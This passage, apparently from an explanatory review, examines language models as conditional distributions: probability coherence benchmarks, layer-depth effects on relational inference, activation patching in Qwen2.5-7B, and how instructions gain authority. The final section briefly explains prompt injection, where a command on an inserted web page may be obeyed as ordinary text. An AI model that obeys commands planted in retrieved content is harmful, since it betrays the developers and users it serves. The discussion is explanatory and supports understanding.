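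A language model's incoherent probability judgements don't contradict the fidelity claim in the same way, because people's judgements are incoherent too. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts a study by Zhu and Griffiths in which GPT-4's judgements about related events broke the rules of probability much as human judgements do. A model that reproduced human writing perfectly would reproduce these errors.

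Some rules are easier to follow than others. On the English questions in *OptimismBench* (2026), Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated two events together as more probable than one of them alone, and Mistral Large did so on 10 per cent of items. In some other languages, Sonnet and Gemini made this mistake on 5 per cent of items. Yet all five models tested in English reversed the expected trend between 28 and 33 per cent of the time when a probability should have moved steadily with the strength of some factor. (The second rule isn't a law of probability, and the right trend depends on the situation.)

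It is also unclear which number counts as a model's judgement. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) notes that first-token probabilities may favour a different answer from the one the model would write, and that an answer's probability is split among its different phrasings. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) extracts coherent probabilities from a model's internal representations and suggests that information may be lost when the model writes its judgement out. But the extraction method imposes the rules of probability, so its coherent results don't show that the model itself follows those rules.

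### Which conditionals a network can compute

Every prompt selects a conditional distribution in a network of any size, but conditioning doesn't explain which of these distributions will be accurate. If factoring is hard, no fast model can accurately continue certain texts that require it, but that limit doesn't explain what a three-layer network can do that a one-layer network can't.

Zhu and colleagues tested how often models correctly completed prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", with names the model had never seen. A one-layer network completed about 10 per cent correctly and a three-layer network about 85 per cent. Accuracy also rose with training. GPT-2 small, already pretrained on ordinary text, got 6 per cent right before extra training on family relations, 38 per cent after 30,000 samples and 99 per cent after 50,000. For small models trained from scratch to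 infer who is whose grandfather, accuracy was still near zero after 50,000 samples and 48 per cent after 100,000. The right answer to each prompt was the same throughout, so an account based only on the ideal conditional can't predict these jumps in accuracy.

A network trained to compute more kinds of conditional distribution may compute each one less well. Lu and colleagues note that covering more varied queries takes more capacity and training time. They cite earlier models trained to predict tokens in any order, which often failed to learn complex data unless training favoured left-to-right order.

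Experiments on a network's internals can show how it computes a conditional. Chlon and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of coin-flip prompts with different numbers of heads. They copied the small part of the internal state that carried the count from one run into the other. This restored 85 to 88 per cent of the difference between the two predictions, while copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect. The model's outputs alone couldn't have shown that it used a count, because a lookup table could produce the same outputs without keeping one.

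### The authority of an instruction

Suppose a developer's system message tells a packing assistant always to include a coat, and a user asks for a list without one. The developer regards the system message as an order that outranks the user's request. In the conditioning account, both messages are tokens in the prefix, and each affects the list only by changing the probability of "coat". If the assistant followed the user in 30 per cent of such conversations in the fine-tuning data, a model that predicted those data perfectly would also leave out the coat 30 per cent of the time.

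Nothing in Bayes' rule gives one speaker more authority than another. Role markers affect the answer only because training has linked them to different behaviour. When a program inserts a web page into the conversation, a command on that page likewise affects the answer only through what the model learned in training. A person can see that the page has no right to give orders, but the model receives the command as more text, and it may obey because in some texts people obey whatever command comes last.

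Evidence suggests that an instruction's effect depends on how its wording relates to the training data. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites work showing that instruction-tuned models do consistently worse with valid phrasings that were absent from training. Su and colleagues mention a 2022 study in which Webson and Pavlick found that models could perform well even with nonsense instructions. Neither result would make sense if models simply recognised an instruction and carried it out.

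The account can describe these effects, but it gives no basis for calling it a mistake when a model leaves out the coat. For that, someone has to decide whose instructions take priority. Developers can then reward answers that follow this ranking, which changes the distribution so that the coat is almost always on the list.
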